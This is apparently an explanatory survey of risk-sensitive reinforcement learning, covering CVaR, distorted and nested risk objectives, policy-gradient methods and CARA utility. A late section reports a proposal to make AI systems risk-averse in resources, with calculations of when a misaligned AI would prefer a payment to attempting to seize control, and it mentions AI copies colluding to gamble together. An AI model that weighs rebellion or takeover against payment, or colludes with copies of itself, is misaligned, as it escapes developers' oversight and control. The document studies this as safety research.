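The agent has to find the best policy and the best b, and it can optimise them in either order. For any fixed b, the best policy is the one with the smallest average shortfall. Finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem as long as the state includes the remaining target, which changes from b to (b − r)/γ after a reward r, where γ is the discount factor. The agent solves this problem for every b and then picks the b that gives the highest value at the start.

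With b = 10 and no discounting, the method solves the second coin example. After heads, the remaining target is 3. The sure 4 meets it, while the gamble falls short by 1.5 on average, so the agent takes the 4. After tails, the remaining target is 10. The sure 4 falls short by 6 and the gamble by 5 on average, so the agent gambles. The average shortfall over both cases is 2.5. The value is therefore 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5, as in the table, and no other target gives a higher value.

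Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy based on the current state and remaining target does as well as any policy that uses the full history. They also used the result to interpret CVaR in a time-consistent way. If the decision-maker specifies a target at the start instead of a CVaR level, the original plan remains best at every later point, as long as the agent keeps updating the target.

The agent needs a fixed target as well as the accumulated reward in its state. With only the accumulated reward added, an agent that applies CVaR at 0.5 to its total return still takes the 4 after tails in the first example, because it has collected nothing by then. The fixed target turns the objective into the average of a function of the total return, which an agent can compute backwards, one step at a time.

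Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended the approach to a wider class of objectives. Their method keeps the whole distribution of future returns for each combination of state and *stock*. The stock is an initial amount plus the rewards so far, rescaled for discounting. At every step, stock plus future return equals the sum of the initial stock and the total return, divided by the discount factor so far. An agent that chooses a good distribution for stock plus future return therefore also gets a good one for initial stock plus total return, as long as rescaling does not change how the objective ranks distributions. Starting with a stock of −b gives the CVaR method above. The method also covers a risk-seeking version of CVaR and objectives that keep the return near a set value. They trained one agent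 on the video game Pong and got it to finish with different chosen scores by changing only its initial stock.

An agent needs no memory in an *optimal stopping* problem, where it watches a changing quantity, such as a share price, and decides when to stop and collect a single reward. It collects nothing before it stops, so it has no accumulated reward to remember. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that a rule based only on the current state and the time can reach the best whole-episode CVaR in this setting.

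Other researchers tried to track a changing risk level instead of a target, so that an agent that began at level 0.5 might continue at level 1 after tails. As Muni and colleagues recount, later work showed that planning algorithms built on this idea can miss the best policy. Godbout and Durand, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), found a problem in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same current level of 0.5. Each starting level requires a different action there, so no single policy based only on the state and the current risk level can be right for all three.

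### Rewarding progress towards the target

Bäuerle and Ott's method has a practical drawback for agents that learn by trial and error: the agent gets no reward along the way, only a single penalty for its shortfall at the end, so it has little information about which actions helped. In problems without a fixed end, the penalty never arrives. Muni and colleagues proved that if the learning algorithm considers only bounded value estimates, as most practical ones do, repeated updates bring the estimates to zero everywhere. The 2011 convergence result holds only for estimates that start with a special unbounded shape.

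Muni and colleagues solve both problems by spreading the penalty over the episode. In terms of the remaining target b, they replace each reward r with

b₊ − (b − r)₊,

the amount by which r reduces the remaining target. With a target of 10, rewards of 7 and then 4 become 7 and then 3, since only 3 of the last 4 were still needed. Penalties work the other way round. If the target is −20 and each step costs 1, the first 20 steps are free and every later step costs the full amount.

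Over an episode, the new rewards add up to b₊ minus the final shortfall. Since b₊ is fixed at the start, the policy with the highest average total also has the smallest average shortfall. The agent now gets feedback at every step, and exact updates converge from any bounded starting estimate, as they do for the ordinary average return.

The remaining target can take any value in a range, so the algorithms round it to a grid. If the grid points are a distance Δ apart, the learned policy's CVaR at level a is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)a) below the best possible. The bound gets looser as a falls, so very cautious objectives need a finer grid. The program can use each observed step to update the values for every target on the grid, because it can calculate how the reward would have changed each target. A single training run therefore covers all risk levels, and the designer sets the level afterwards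 by choosing the starting target. Muni and colleagues tested this only on a grid world small enough to store every value in a table.

### Objectives that weight several levels

CVaR does not measure how large the returns above its quantile are. Suppose that, in the first coin example, the agent could pick up an extra 5 after heads at no risk. Its CVaR at level 0.5 would be 5 whether or not it took the money, so maximising CVaR gives it no reason to do so. Rigter showed that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and developed a planning method that picks the one with the highest average return.

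Another remedy is to use an objective that gives every episode some weight. The distorted value under a concave h is also called a *spectral risk measure*, and any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The worst-of-two distortion, for example, averages the CVaRs at all levels a between 0 and 1, with weights proportional to a.

Each CVaR in the mixture has its own target. Combining them gives a concave curve U with a kink at each target, instead of a single kink at b, and the agent has to maximise the average of U(G). The shape of U depends on the quantiles of the return, which depend on the policy, and the policy depends on U.

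Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, deals with this circularity by alternating between two steps. It first builds U from the quantiles of the current policy's return distribution. It then holds U fixed and trains a policy to maximise the average of U(G), using the accumulated reward and the current discount factor as extra inputs. It repeats these steps until the result stabilises.

Moghimi and Ku proved that, with exact computation, the value never falls from one round to the next and so converges. This does not guarantee the best policy, as the first coin example shows. Suppose the algorithm starts with the plan to take the 4. Half of the returns are then 4, so the 0.5-quantile, the lowest return that at least half of the episodes do not exceed, is 4. With a target of 4, the sure amount never falls short, while the gamble falls short half the time. The algorithm therefore keeps the 4, and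 its value stays at 4 although 5 is possible. For a single CVaR, searching over all targets avoids this problem, but they judge that such a search would take too much computation when there are many targets at once.

In their experiments the method mostly worked as intended. On a task of deciding when to use an option to sell an asset at a fixed price, they trained agents at CVaR levels 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and each agent scored best at the level it was trained on. On the windy spacecraft landing task, an objective that weighted average return and CVaR at 0.2 equally did better on CVaR at 0.2 than training on that measure alone (−2.9 against −13.5), and it also had a higher average return (31.7 against 22.3). An agent that learns nothing from its good episodes may well learn more slowly, which would explain the result, but results on this task varied widely between training runs, so the comparison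 is only suggestive.

Moghimi and Ku also showed how to work out the risk attitude that the agent in effect holds later in the episode. Let q be the a-quantile of the total return at the start, s the discounted reward so far and c the current discount factor. The level a then becomes

F_later((q − s)/c),

where F_later is the cumulative distribution of the remaining return. This is the share of possible continuations that would leave the total at or below q. In the first coin example q is 10, and after tails every continuation of the plan leaves the total at 10 or less. The level therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, which makes the agent risk-neutral and explains why it gambles. In the second example the level also rises to 1 after tails, but after heads it drops to 0, where only the worst outcome counts. For a mixture of CVaRs, the weights on the different levels change as well.

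The formula can mislead when many episodes tie at the quantile. If heads pays 6 instead of 7 in the second example, the best plan is the same, but it now often returns exactly 10 after either heads or tails. Moghimi and Ku's version of the formula for ties divides the tied episodes in proportion, which gives a level of 2/3 after tails. The gamble is worth only 2.5 at that level, so an agent acting on it would take the 4 instead of gambling.

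### Improving the policy directly

An agent can also learn without targets. *Policy gradient* methods give the policy adjustable parameters θ, run a batch of episodes, and change θ slightly in the direction that raises the objective. They suit a whole-episode objective because they score complete episodes and never recompute the plan partway through.

Vijayan and Prashanth derived the gradient of the distorted value. The derivation starts from the fact that θ affects the objective only through the cumulative distribution F of the return. Raising F(z) makes returns of z or less more likely, which lowers the distorted value at a rate of h′(F(z)). The gradient is therefore

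∇(distorted value) = −∫ h′(F(z)) ∇F(z) dz.

The gradient ∇F(z) can be found from the probability of each episode, which is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ. Let L be the sum of ∇ log π(action | state) over the steps of an episode, where π is the policy. Moving θ in the direction of L makes that episode more likely. ∇F(z) is the average of L over all episodes, with L set to zero for episodes that return more than z.

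The average of L over all episodes is zero, because the probabilities must still sum to one. Putting these facts together gives

∇(distorted value) = E[L × w(G)], where w(G) = ∫ h′(F(z)) dz from the lowest possible return up to G.

If h is the identity, w(G) is the return itself up to a constant, and the formula is the standard policy gradient.

To estimate the gradient, the algorithm sorts the m returns in the batch from worst to best. The worst episode gets weight 0. Each later episode gets the weight of the one before it, plus the gap between their returns times h′(k/m), where k is the rank of the lower of the two. The algorithm multiplies each episode's L by its weight, averages the results and takes a small step in that direction. For CVaR, this calculation pushes down the probability of each episode whose return is below the quantile, in proportion to how far below it is, and leaves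 the others alone. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) uses the equivalent formula for costs, with a learned return distribution in place of the sorted batch.

A simpler rule multiplies each return by h′ at its own rank. Pachal, Maniyar and Prashanth (2026), in *Policy Newton Methods for Distortion Riskmetrics*, use it in their experiments to reduce noise, on the grounds that the terms it leaves out average zero. In general they do not. Suppose an agent picks either action A, which always returns 4, or action B, which always returns 10, and that a batch of four episodes contains two of each. Every distortion should favour B. With worst-of-two, for which h′(u) = 2(1 − u), the weights are:

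| Rank | Action | Return | h′ at rank | Weight from gaps | Return × h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The weights from gaps total 12 for B and 0 for A, so the policy moves towards B. The simpler rule gives totals of 10 for A and 5 for B, so the policy moves towards A, the worse action. Subtracting 10 from every return would correct the direction in this case, but a constant shift should make no difference. The version with gaps needs only a running sum over the sorted returns, so the simpler rule has little advantage except lower noise.

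### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The estimate from gaps is slightly biased because the algorithm has to estimate F from the same batch. Vijayan and Prashanth proved that its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/m. They also proved that if the algorithm makes N updates, with √N episodes each and a step size of 1/√N, and then picks one of the resulting policies at random, the expected squared length of the gradient at that policy is at most a constant times 1/√N. They proved a similar result for learning from episodes generated by a different policy, which is useful when trying out the new policy would be dangerous.

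The proof requires h to have bounded first and second derivatives. This covers worst-of-n for whole numbers n, but excludes CVaR, which has a kink, and the Wang distortion and the square root, whose slopes are infinite at one end. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover several of the distortions designers use most. Yu and colleagues separately proved convergence for CVaR in a version of the problem where returns take a fixed set of values.

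A gradient near zero means only that small changes to the policy barely change the objective. The policy could be the best one, merely better than similar policies, or at a *saddle point*, where the objective rises in some directions and falls in others.

Pachal and colleagues address saddle points with a *policy Newton* method, which also estimates the objective's curvature. With g as the estimated gradient and H as the matrix of estimated second derivatives, the algorithm takes the step d that maximises

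g·d + ½ d·Hd − (α/6)‖d‖³.

The last term, where α is a positive constant, discourages long steps, for which the estimates are unreliable. At a saddle point g is zero, so an ordinary gradient method has no direction to follow. The middle term is still positive in any direction that curves upwards, so the algorithm moves that way. Pachal and colleagues proved that their method reaches a policy where the gradient is small and no direction curves upwards by more than a small amount. This rules out saddle points except where the curvature is zero in some direction. The policy may still not be the best overall, and the proof also requires h to have a bounded third derivative.

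In the newer paper's proof, the number of episodes grows as ε^(−3.5), where ε is the allowed size of the gradient. The equivalent bound for Vijayan and Prashanth's older method grows as ε^(−6). The newer paper lists the older bound as ε^(−2), which makes that method look more efficient, because this figure counts updates instead of episodes and uses ε to limit the squared gradient. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't show which method learns faster in practice.

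Both proofs concern policies that depend only on the current state. In the second coin example, no policy of this kind can achieve a CVaR above 4. Reaching 5 requires including the accumulated reward in the policy's input.

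## The view that risk should be judged at every step

An agent that judges risk over the whole episode may have to remember its past rewards, and its original plan may call for gambling after bad luck. A designer can avoid both problems by applying the distortion again at every step, to the value of whatever comes next. Researchers call such objectives nested, iterated or dynamic. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that a dynamic risk measure need not be nested, although reinforcement learning researchers usually treat the terms as synonyms.

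### The recursion

Let D stand for the distorted value taken over the chance events of a single step. The best achievable value of state s at time t is then

V_t(s) = max over actions of D[ r + γV_{t+1}(s′) ],

where the reward r and the next state s′ are random and V is zero after the last step. Written out for a fixed policy, the objective is D[r₀ + γD[r₁ + γD[r₂ + …]]]. With the plain average in place of D, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

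In the first coin example, with CVaR at level 0.5, the gamble after tails is worth 0 and the sure amount is worth 4, so the agent takes the 4. Before the toss, it therefore faces equal chances of 20 and 4, and this prospect is worth 4. The agent's plan for tails matches the choice it will make if tails comes up.

The agent never has reason to change its plan midway, because it values the plan using the same later values it will use when it gets there. The operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that, under mild conditions, only a recursion of this kind is time-consistent. Coache and Jaimungal list the conditions in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (2025): a reward of zero has a value of zero, higher rewards never lower the value, and a reward already known counts at face value. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) contrasts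 this with the approach most common among practitioners, which applies a whole-episode measure to all the remaining costs at each point. That approach is simpler to compute, but it produces the reversals in the coin example.

Ordinary dynamic programming works under the same conditions and has both guarantees that greedy distorted updates lack. A better choice in a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one, so the agent can solve the last step first and work backwards. With γ below 1, exact updates also converge, because D never changes by more than the largest change in the values of the next states. The agent needs no memory of past rewards, because a known reward shifts every option equally.

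Coache and Jaimungal also let the distortion vary with the state. A robot could use a stricter CVaR level near people than in an empty corridor and still be time-consistent.

### What the distortion costs over many steps

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of losing 1 unit. The mean loss is 1. Under CVaR at level 0.1, the whole-episode value is a loss of about 3.0, because the worst tenth of episodes includes all those with three or more losses and some with two. The nested value is a loss of 10, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step includes the entire 1% chance of a loss, which gives an average loss of 0.1 per step over 100 steps. Fewer than one episode in ten million loses that much.

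The gap arises because independent risks average out over an episode. Most steps go well even in an unlucky episode, so the worst tenth of episodes is only moderately worse than the mean. A nested distortion gives extra weight to bad outcomes at each step separately, so its effects add up without this averaging. Over 10,000 steps, the mean loss is 100 and the whole-episode value is a loss of about 118, but the nested value is a loss of 1,000.

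The gap between the two values depends on the distortion. Worst-of-two values the 100 steps at a loss of 1.5 when applied to the whole episode and 2.0 when nested. Risk-seeking agents err in the opposite direction. If each step offered a 1% chance of winning 1, an agent that averaged the best tenth of outcomes at every step would value the episode at 10.

The nested value also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. Suppose random disturbances give the robot's return over an hour a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the hour is one step, a Wang distortion with η = 0.5 lowers the value by 0.5. If a faster controller splits the hour into 100 independent steps, each step's return has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the distortion subtracts 0.05 per step, or 5 in total. The return over the hour has the same distribution in both cases, but the agent with the faster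 controller will give up much more reward to avoid the disturbances.

The nested value can also depend on when the agent learns the outcome. Rigter illustrates the difference between the two kinds of objective with a chain of random moves that ends in one of four equally likely states. If these return 0, 10, 20 and 30, the whole-episode CVaR at level 0.5 is 5. When two successive fair coin tosses decide the outcome, the nested value is 0, because it counts only the worse result of each toss. With a single draw, it would also be 5. *RA-PbRL* (2024) contains a similar example, in which two policies have identical return distributions and a whole-episode CVaR of 0.41, but nested values of 0.33 and 0.36.

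A nested objective is usually more cautious than a whole-episode one, but not always. Suppose a first draw gives a return of 0 with probability 0.4, and otherwise a second draw gives 0 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.95. At level 0.5, the whole-episode CVaR is 1.4 and the nested CVaR is 1.8. The nested objective gives little weight to the good result of the first draw, so the small risk that follows it has little effect on the nested value.

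### Learning a value that is not an average

The distorted value of a step depends on the whole distribution of possible next outcomes, but the agent observes only one of them in each transition.

Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, dealt with this by simulating extra transitions from every state the agent visited. That takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible where the agent cannot try the same situation twice, as in a live market. Coache and colleagues later replaced the extra simulations with *scoring functions*. A scoring function penalises an estimate based on the outcome, and the correct estimate has the lowest average penalty. Squared error is a scoring function for the mean, and the quantile regression loss is one for a quantile. No scoring function exists for CVaR alone, but some exist for a quantile and its CVaR together,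 so a network can learn both from single transitions.

*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) describes a simpler method for a different risk measure, the *expectile*. The agent runs ordinary value learning but weights the errors unequally. At a setting of 0.9, an outcome worse than estimated moves the estimate nine times as far as one that is better by the same amount. With a table of values and suitable step sizes, the estimates converge to the optimal nested values. However, an expectile is not a distorted value, because no single h reproduces it.

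### Guarding against a wrong simulator

An agent that trains in a simulator may meet different probabilities in use. Coache and Jaimungal's 2025 method therefore scores each action by the worst distribution that lies close to the estimated one. They measure the distance between two distributions F and G by

√( ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du ),

which is roughly the typical gap between their quantiles. All distributions within a distance ε of the estimate form a *Wasserstein ball*.

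For a concave h, the worst distribution in the ball lowers each quantile in proportion to h′(u), which reduces the distorted value by ε√(∫h′(u)²du). For CVaR at level a, the reduction is ε/√a. Because the reduction is the same for every action, adding the ball by itself does not change the agent's policy if all episodes have the same number of steps.

Coache and Jaimungal avoid this by also requiring the distributions in the ball to have the estimate's mean and standard deviation. The worst case can then differ from the estimate only in shape, and the resulting penalty depends on the action. Their formula implies that, once ε is large enough, the estimated shape no longer matters. The value of a step becomes its mean minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and for CVaR at level 0.1 the multiple is 3.

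The training algorithm uses four networks. The first learns the cumulative distribution of the outcome, which is the reward plus the next state's value, using a scoring function for whole distributions. The second learns the mean of that distribution. For each observed transition, the algorithm looks up the outcome's rank in the distribution and moves the outcome to where it would be in the worst case. The third network learns the robust value from these altered outcomes, also using a scoring function. The fourth network is the policy. Its gradient is the usual slope of the value with respect to the action, plus a correction for how the action changes the distribution. The correction vanishes as ε goes to zero.

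They tested the method on a simulated investor who divides money among eight stocks 12 times over six months. The risk levels were mild (CVaR at 0.9 and 0.8, in the convention used here). Without robustness, the agent mixed high-return stocks with steadier ones. As ε grew, it moved towards equal shares in all eight and earned less. A larger ε can help only if the real market differs from the simulator, so a designer needs some idea of how wrong the simulator might be. They suggest building a second, deliberately different environment and choosing an ε just large enough for the agent to do reasonably well there.

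### Learning from two samples at a time

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, chose a distortion that is easy to estimate in the first place. A *Markov risk measure* is a nested measure whose valuation at each step depends on the past only through the current state. In theirs, the agent draws a small batch of possible next states and computes a cautious score from it. For two draws with values v₁ and v₂, the score is

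(1 − k)(v₁ + v₂)/2 + k min(v₁, v₂),

where k is between 0 and 1.

The second term is the worst-of-two distortion, so if a single draw has cumulative distribution F, the average score is the mean of a distribution whose cumulative probability is

(1 − k)F + k[1 − (1 − F)²] = F + kF(1 − F).

The method thus applies the distortion h(u) = u + ku(1 − u), which is risk-neutral at k = 0 and worst-of-two at k = 1. No outcome is weighted at more than 1 + k times its probability. In the 100-step example, k = 0.5 gives a nested loss of only about 1.5.

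The agent can treat each score as an ordinary noisy observation, because the scores average out to exactly the right value. But it needs two independent draws from the same state and action, which usually requires a simulator. The agent then continues the episode from one of the two next states, picked at random.

Ruszczyński and Zhang tested the method on an assignment problem. Eight jobs arrive one at a time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent must assign each job to one of eight workers with different skill levels, and can use each worker only once. The reward is the job's value times the worker's skill. In a noisier version, the agent receives the job's full value with a probability equal to the worker's skill, and nothing otherwise.

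They proved that, in the version without noise, the best risk-averse policy is the same as the best risk-neutral policy if job values followed F + kF(1 − F) instead of F. The risk-averse agent therefore acts as if future jobs will be worse than they really are. With two jobs left, a risk-neutral agent gives its better worker to the current job if that job is worth more than 0.5, the expected value of the last one. At k = 0.5, the risk-averse agent's threshold is about 0.42, so it uses its better worker sooner.

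The results over 10,000 test episodes, with k = 0.5 for the averse agent, were:

| Rewards | Agent | Mean total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Neutral | 2.449 | 0.608 |
| Without noise | Averse | 2.432 | 0.585 |
| With noise | Neutral | 2.452 | 0.882 |
| With noise | Averse | 2.427 | 0.871 |

Without noise, the averse agent gave up 0.7% of its mean reward and reduced the standard deviation by 3.8%. With noise, it gave up 1.0% and reduced the standard deviation by 1.2%, a reduction small enough to be due to chance if the two agents faced different test episodes. Ruszczyński and Zhang say the differences are small because risk is hard to control in this problem. The mild distortion probably contributes too.

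In a second test, the agent repeatedly divided three units of capital among five options with unknown average payoffs. Over four stages, the risk-averse agent sometimes had both a higher mean and a lower spread. The researchers suspect that caution compensated for the crude formula the agent used to estimate values. Over eight stages the usual trade-off returned, and the risk-averse agent had a lower mean (12.96 against 13.01) and a lower standard deviation (2.34 against 2.41).

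Long episodes are harder in theory. Ruszczyński and Zhang bounded the *regret*, the total amount by which the policies used in training fall short of the best one. For eight stages, the bound contains a factor of 8 for a neutral agent, about 49 for k = 0.5 and 255 for worst-of-two. In both risk-averse cases, the factor grows exponentially with the number of stages. The bound is only an upper limit, but earlier researchers proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for at least one other nested measure.

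### Whether the extra caution is a mistake

Zhou and colleagues object that nested measures are short-sighted and that people care about the risk of the whole process. In their example of two successive gambles, an agent using nested CVaR at level 0.1 pays to avoid both, which gives it a whole-episode CVaR of −10 instead of 79.

Rigter and Delage both add that nested values are hard to interpret. Past returns alone are not enough to check a nested value, because it also depends on the order in which chance events occurred.

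One reply is that the nested value can be read as the sure amount the agent would accept in place of everything still to come. A designer who would not accept a sure loss of 10 to avoid the 100 steps should not train an agent that would.

A better reply comes from the theory of robust decisions. Coache and Jaimungal (2022) explain that a risk measure such as CVaR equals the worst average over a set of altered probabilities. For nested CVaR at level 0.1, an imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to ten at every step. In the 100-step example, the opponent raises the chance of a loss from 1% to 10%, and the mean loss becomes 10. A wrong probability affects every step, so its effect does not average out over an episode as bad luck does. If the designer's 1% might really be 10%, a value of −10 is a reasonable worst case. However, the risk level fixes the size of the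 possible error in advance, so the agent does not learn it from data.

Others defend nesting on practical grounds. Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, interpret time consistency to mean that the decision-maker will carry out the planned decisions. This matters most for an investor or a program that replans, because its whole-episode value may be based on choices it will never make. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies nested measures to training on human preferences because they provide a Bellman equation, even though they are more conservative.

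A designer who wants to keep the recursion but make the agent less cautious can use a milder distortion at each step. In the 100-step example, nested CVaR at level 0.33 gives the same loss of 3.0 as whole-episode CVaR at level 0.1. But over 10,000 steps the matching level is 0.85, so the designer has to choose a new level for each episode length.

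## The view that risk attitude belongs in the utility function

Whole-episode and nested distortions can give the same policy very different values, and it isn't obvious which value a designer should use. Economists usually avoid this choice by leaving the probabilities undistorted. In their account, an agent is cautious because each extra unit of reward is worth less to it than the one before, so losing ten units lowers its utility more than gaining ten raises it. The designer picks a utility function u that levels off as the return G grows, and trains the agent to maximise the average of u(G).

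### A curve that levels off

The most important example here is *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA),

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is wealth or total reward. The curve is steep at first and then flattens out just below 1. A larger coefficient α makes it flatten sooner, which makes the agent more cautious. The agent's *certainty equivalent* for a gamble, the sure amount that it values equally, is −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αG)]. With α = 0.1, the delivery robot's crowded hall has a certainty equivalent of 8.6, so the robot takes the outside route, which always returns 11.

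An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the independence axiom that Yaari replaced, so its preferences don't reverse after a coin toss, and it never needs to randomise. Under most utility functions it must remember its past rewards, because they determine its position on the utility curve. CARA utility is an exception, because a reward c that the agent already has multiplies e^(−αG) by the same factor, e^(−αc), for every option and so doesn't change their ranking.

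Without discounting, CARA also gives the same value whether the agent applies it once to the whole episode or again at every step. For the robot whose return over an hour is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, CARA subtracts α/2 times the variance. The variances of independent steps add up, so with α = 1 the deduction is 0.5 however many steps the controller divides the hour into. A nested Wang distortion subtracted 0.5 for one step and 5 for a hundred. With discounting, the agent has to use a smaller coefficient at later steps, but it still needs no memory of its rewards.

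### Small stakes and large ones

The two kinds of aversion differ most clearly when the prizes change in size. Here an agent chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing:

| Sure amount | Possible prize | Gamble's value, CARA with α = 0.01 | Gamble's value, worst-of-two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $40 | $100 | $38 | $25 |
| $40,000 | $100,000 | $69 | $25,000 |

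The distorted value grows in proportion to the prize, so the worst-of-two agent takes the sure amount at every prize size. The CARA agent gambles when the prize is $1, narrowly declines to gamble when it is $100, and would accept $70 in place of an even chance of $100,000. The distortion therefore makes an agent equally cautious about small and large prizes, while a fixed utility curve can leave it almost risk-neutral about small prizes and extremely cautious about large ones.

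Large losses have the opposite effect on a CARA agent, because its utility is bounded above but not below. With α = 0.01, the agent refuses any 50–50 bet that could lose it $70, however much it could win. It would also give up a near-certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Worst-of-three would give a loss that rare only about three times its true weight.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

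Insensitivity to huge prizes could make an AI system safer, though it looks like a defect in an investor. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse in *resources* such as money and computing power. Unlike return, resources in this sense are things an AI can spend on whatever it values.

They are concerned about an AI that turns out *misaligned*, with goals its developers did not intend, and considers seizing control. Suppose it gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and values resources in proportion to their amount. To dissuade it, the developers would have to offer it more than half of everything it could seize. If its utility instead levels off early enough, a small guaranteed amount can be worth more to it than the gamble.

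Thornley and MacAskill illustrate this with α = 0.01 per dollar. Rebelling has a 0.5 chance of success, which brings the AI resources worth W dollars, and failure leaves it with nothing. Utility cannot exceed 1, so rebelling has a utility below 0.5 however large W is. If the AI cooperates, it expects the developers to pay the promised x dollars with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise. Cooperating therefore has utility 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is above 100 ln 51, or about $393. They round this up to $394. This is the present value of all future payments, so if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day.

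In general, if p is the probability of payment and q the probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed

(1/α) ln( p / (p − q) ).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, $82 is enough. With p = 0.501, the payment must be about $622. If q is as large as p, no payment is enough when W is very large. The proposal therefore depends much more on the AI trusting its developers than on the size of the payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of winning. They hope that developers can first pay weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and do safety research.

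The coefficient also has an upper limit, because an AI that is too risk-averse would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. A coefficient ten thousand times smaller raises the necessary payment to about $3.9 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think developers could still afford for a very capable AI.

They do not evaluate the same choice with a distorted value, but the calculation is short. Under worst-of-three, an agent weights the prize by the cube of its probability, so rebelling is worth W/8 and cooperating for a payment of x is worth 0.133x. The agent cooperates only if x exceeds 94% of W, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral agent. For any fixed payment, the agent rebels if W is large enough.

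CVaR at level 0.5 gives a very different result. Failed rebellions fill the worst half of outcomes, so rebelling is worth nothing. Cooperating is worth 0.02x, because payment takes up 1 of the 50 percentage points in the worst half, so the agent would cooperate for a cent. But if the chance of success rises to 51% and the chance of payment to 52%, rebelling is worth 0.02W and cooperating 0.04x, and the payment must exceed half of W. Whether CVaR prevents a rebellion therefore depends on whether the AI's chance of success is above or below the cut-off.

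### Four reasons for choosing CARA

In an appendix, Thornley and MacAskill give four reasons for preferring constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other kinds of risk aversion. They compare it with constant relative risk aversion, under which a richer agent takes larger risks, and with rank-dependent utility, which combines a utility curve with distorted probabilities.

One reason to use CARA utility is that it is bounded above. Without a bound, they argue, some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, however small its chance of success. This is a good argument against combining unbounded utility with true probabilities or a mild distortion. It doesn't apply to CVaR, which ignores any prize whose probability is at most one minus its level. It also doesn't rule out rank-dependent utility, which can use a bounded utility function.

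They also say that a CARA agent does not become bolder as it gets richer. That is true, and no other risk-averse utility function has this property. But an agent that maximises a distorted value has it too, at least for money it already has, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome does not change how the agent ranks its options.

The difference appears when the agent's other wealth is uncertain. This is the basis for the argument that CARA is easy to reward accurately. Suppose an agent can accept a bet that wins $200 or loses $100 with equal chances. Under worst-of-two, a single bet is worth −$25, so the agent refuses it. Two independent bets together are worth −$12.50, so an agent that already holds one bet does better by accepting a second. A trainer who doesn't know what other bets the agent expects to face therefore can't tell which answer to reward. A CARA agent gives the same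 answer whatever independent risks it already carries. This is probably the most useful of the four advantages, because developers may know little about what an AI expects to receive elsewhere.

The remaining reason is *reflective stability*, meaning that an AI that thinks carefully about its CARA preferences should find no inconsistency that would lead it to abandon them. Expected utility maximisers avoid the standard *money pumps*, which are sequences of trades that are certain to leave an agent worse off. Thornley and MacAskill add that an objection based on repeated choices is a problem for rank-dependent utility but not for CARA.

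### Many repeated choices

The objection starts from the fact that independent gambles tend to average out. Here is the same $200-or-$100 bet, offered several times:

| Number of bets | Average total gain | Worst-of-two value | CARA certainty equivalent, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$36 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$71 |
| 3 | $150 | $9 | −$107 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 | −$3,554 |

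The worst-of-two agent refuses a single bet but accepts a package of three. It values a package of a hundred bets at close to their average, so its risk aversion almost disappears over a long series.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended rank-dependent preferences in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, arguing that a rational person may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, including how bad the worst one is, as well as about their average utility. Johanna Thoma replied in 2019 that people make each choice as part of a long series. Buchak's theory leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility if people should evaluate the whole series. If they may instead evaluate choices one at a time, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk, because what it recommends depends on how they group their choices.

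H. Orri Stefánsson pointed out that an agent may take the long view and still miss its benefits. An agent that expects to refuse all later bets has no reason to accept the current one, even if accepting the whole series would be better by its own standards. Stefánsson compares this to a tragedy of the commons among a person's successive selves. Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2023 that the long-run arguments do not make risk-averse theories redundant, because agents who follow those theories would still act cautiously in many realistic situations.

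For a reinforcement learning agent, much of this dispute is about whether to use a whole-episode or a nested objective. A whole-episode worst-of-two agent accepts all hundred bets, and its trained policy commits it to doing so, whereas a nested agent values the series at −$2,500 and refuses them all. However, the averaging argument needs many independent bets of similar size, so it gives little help with a single decision that could end the series, such as whether to rebel.

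Thornley and MacAskill raise a related worry that risk-averse copies of the same AI might agree to gamble together because their combined result would be fairly predictable. Copies with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would not, because under CARA the certainty equivalent of a set of independent bets is the sum of their individual certainty equivalents.

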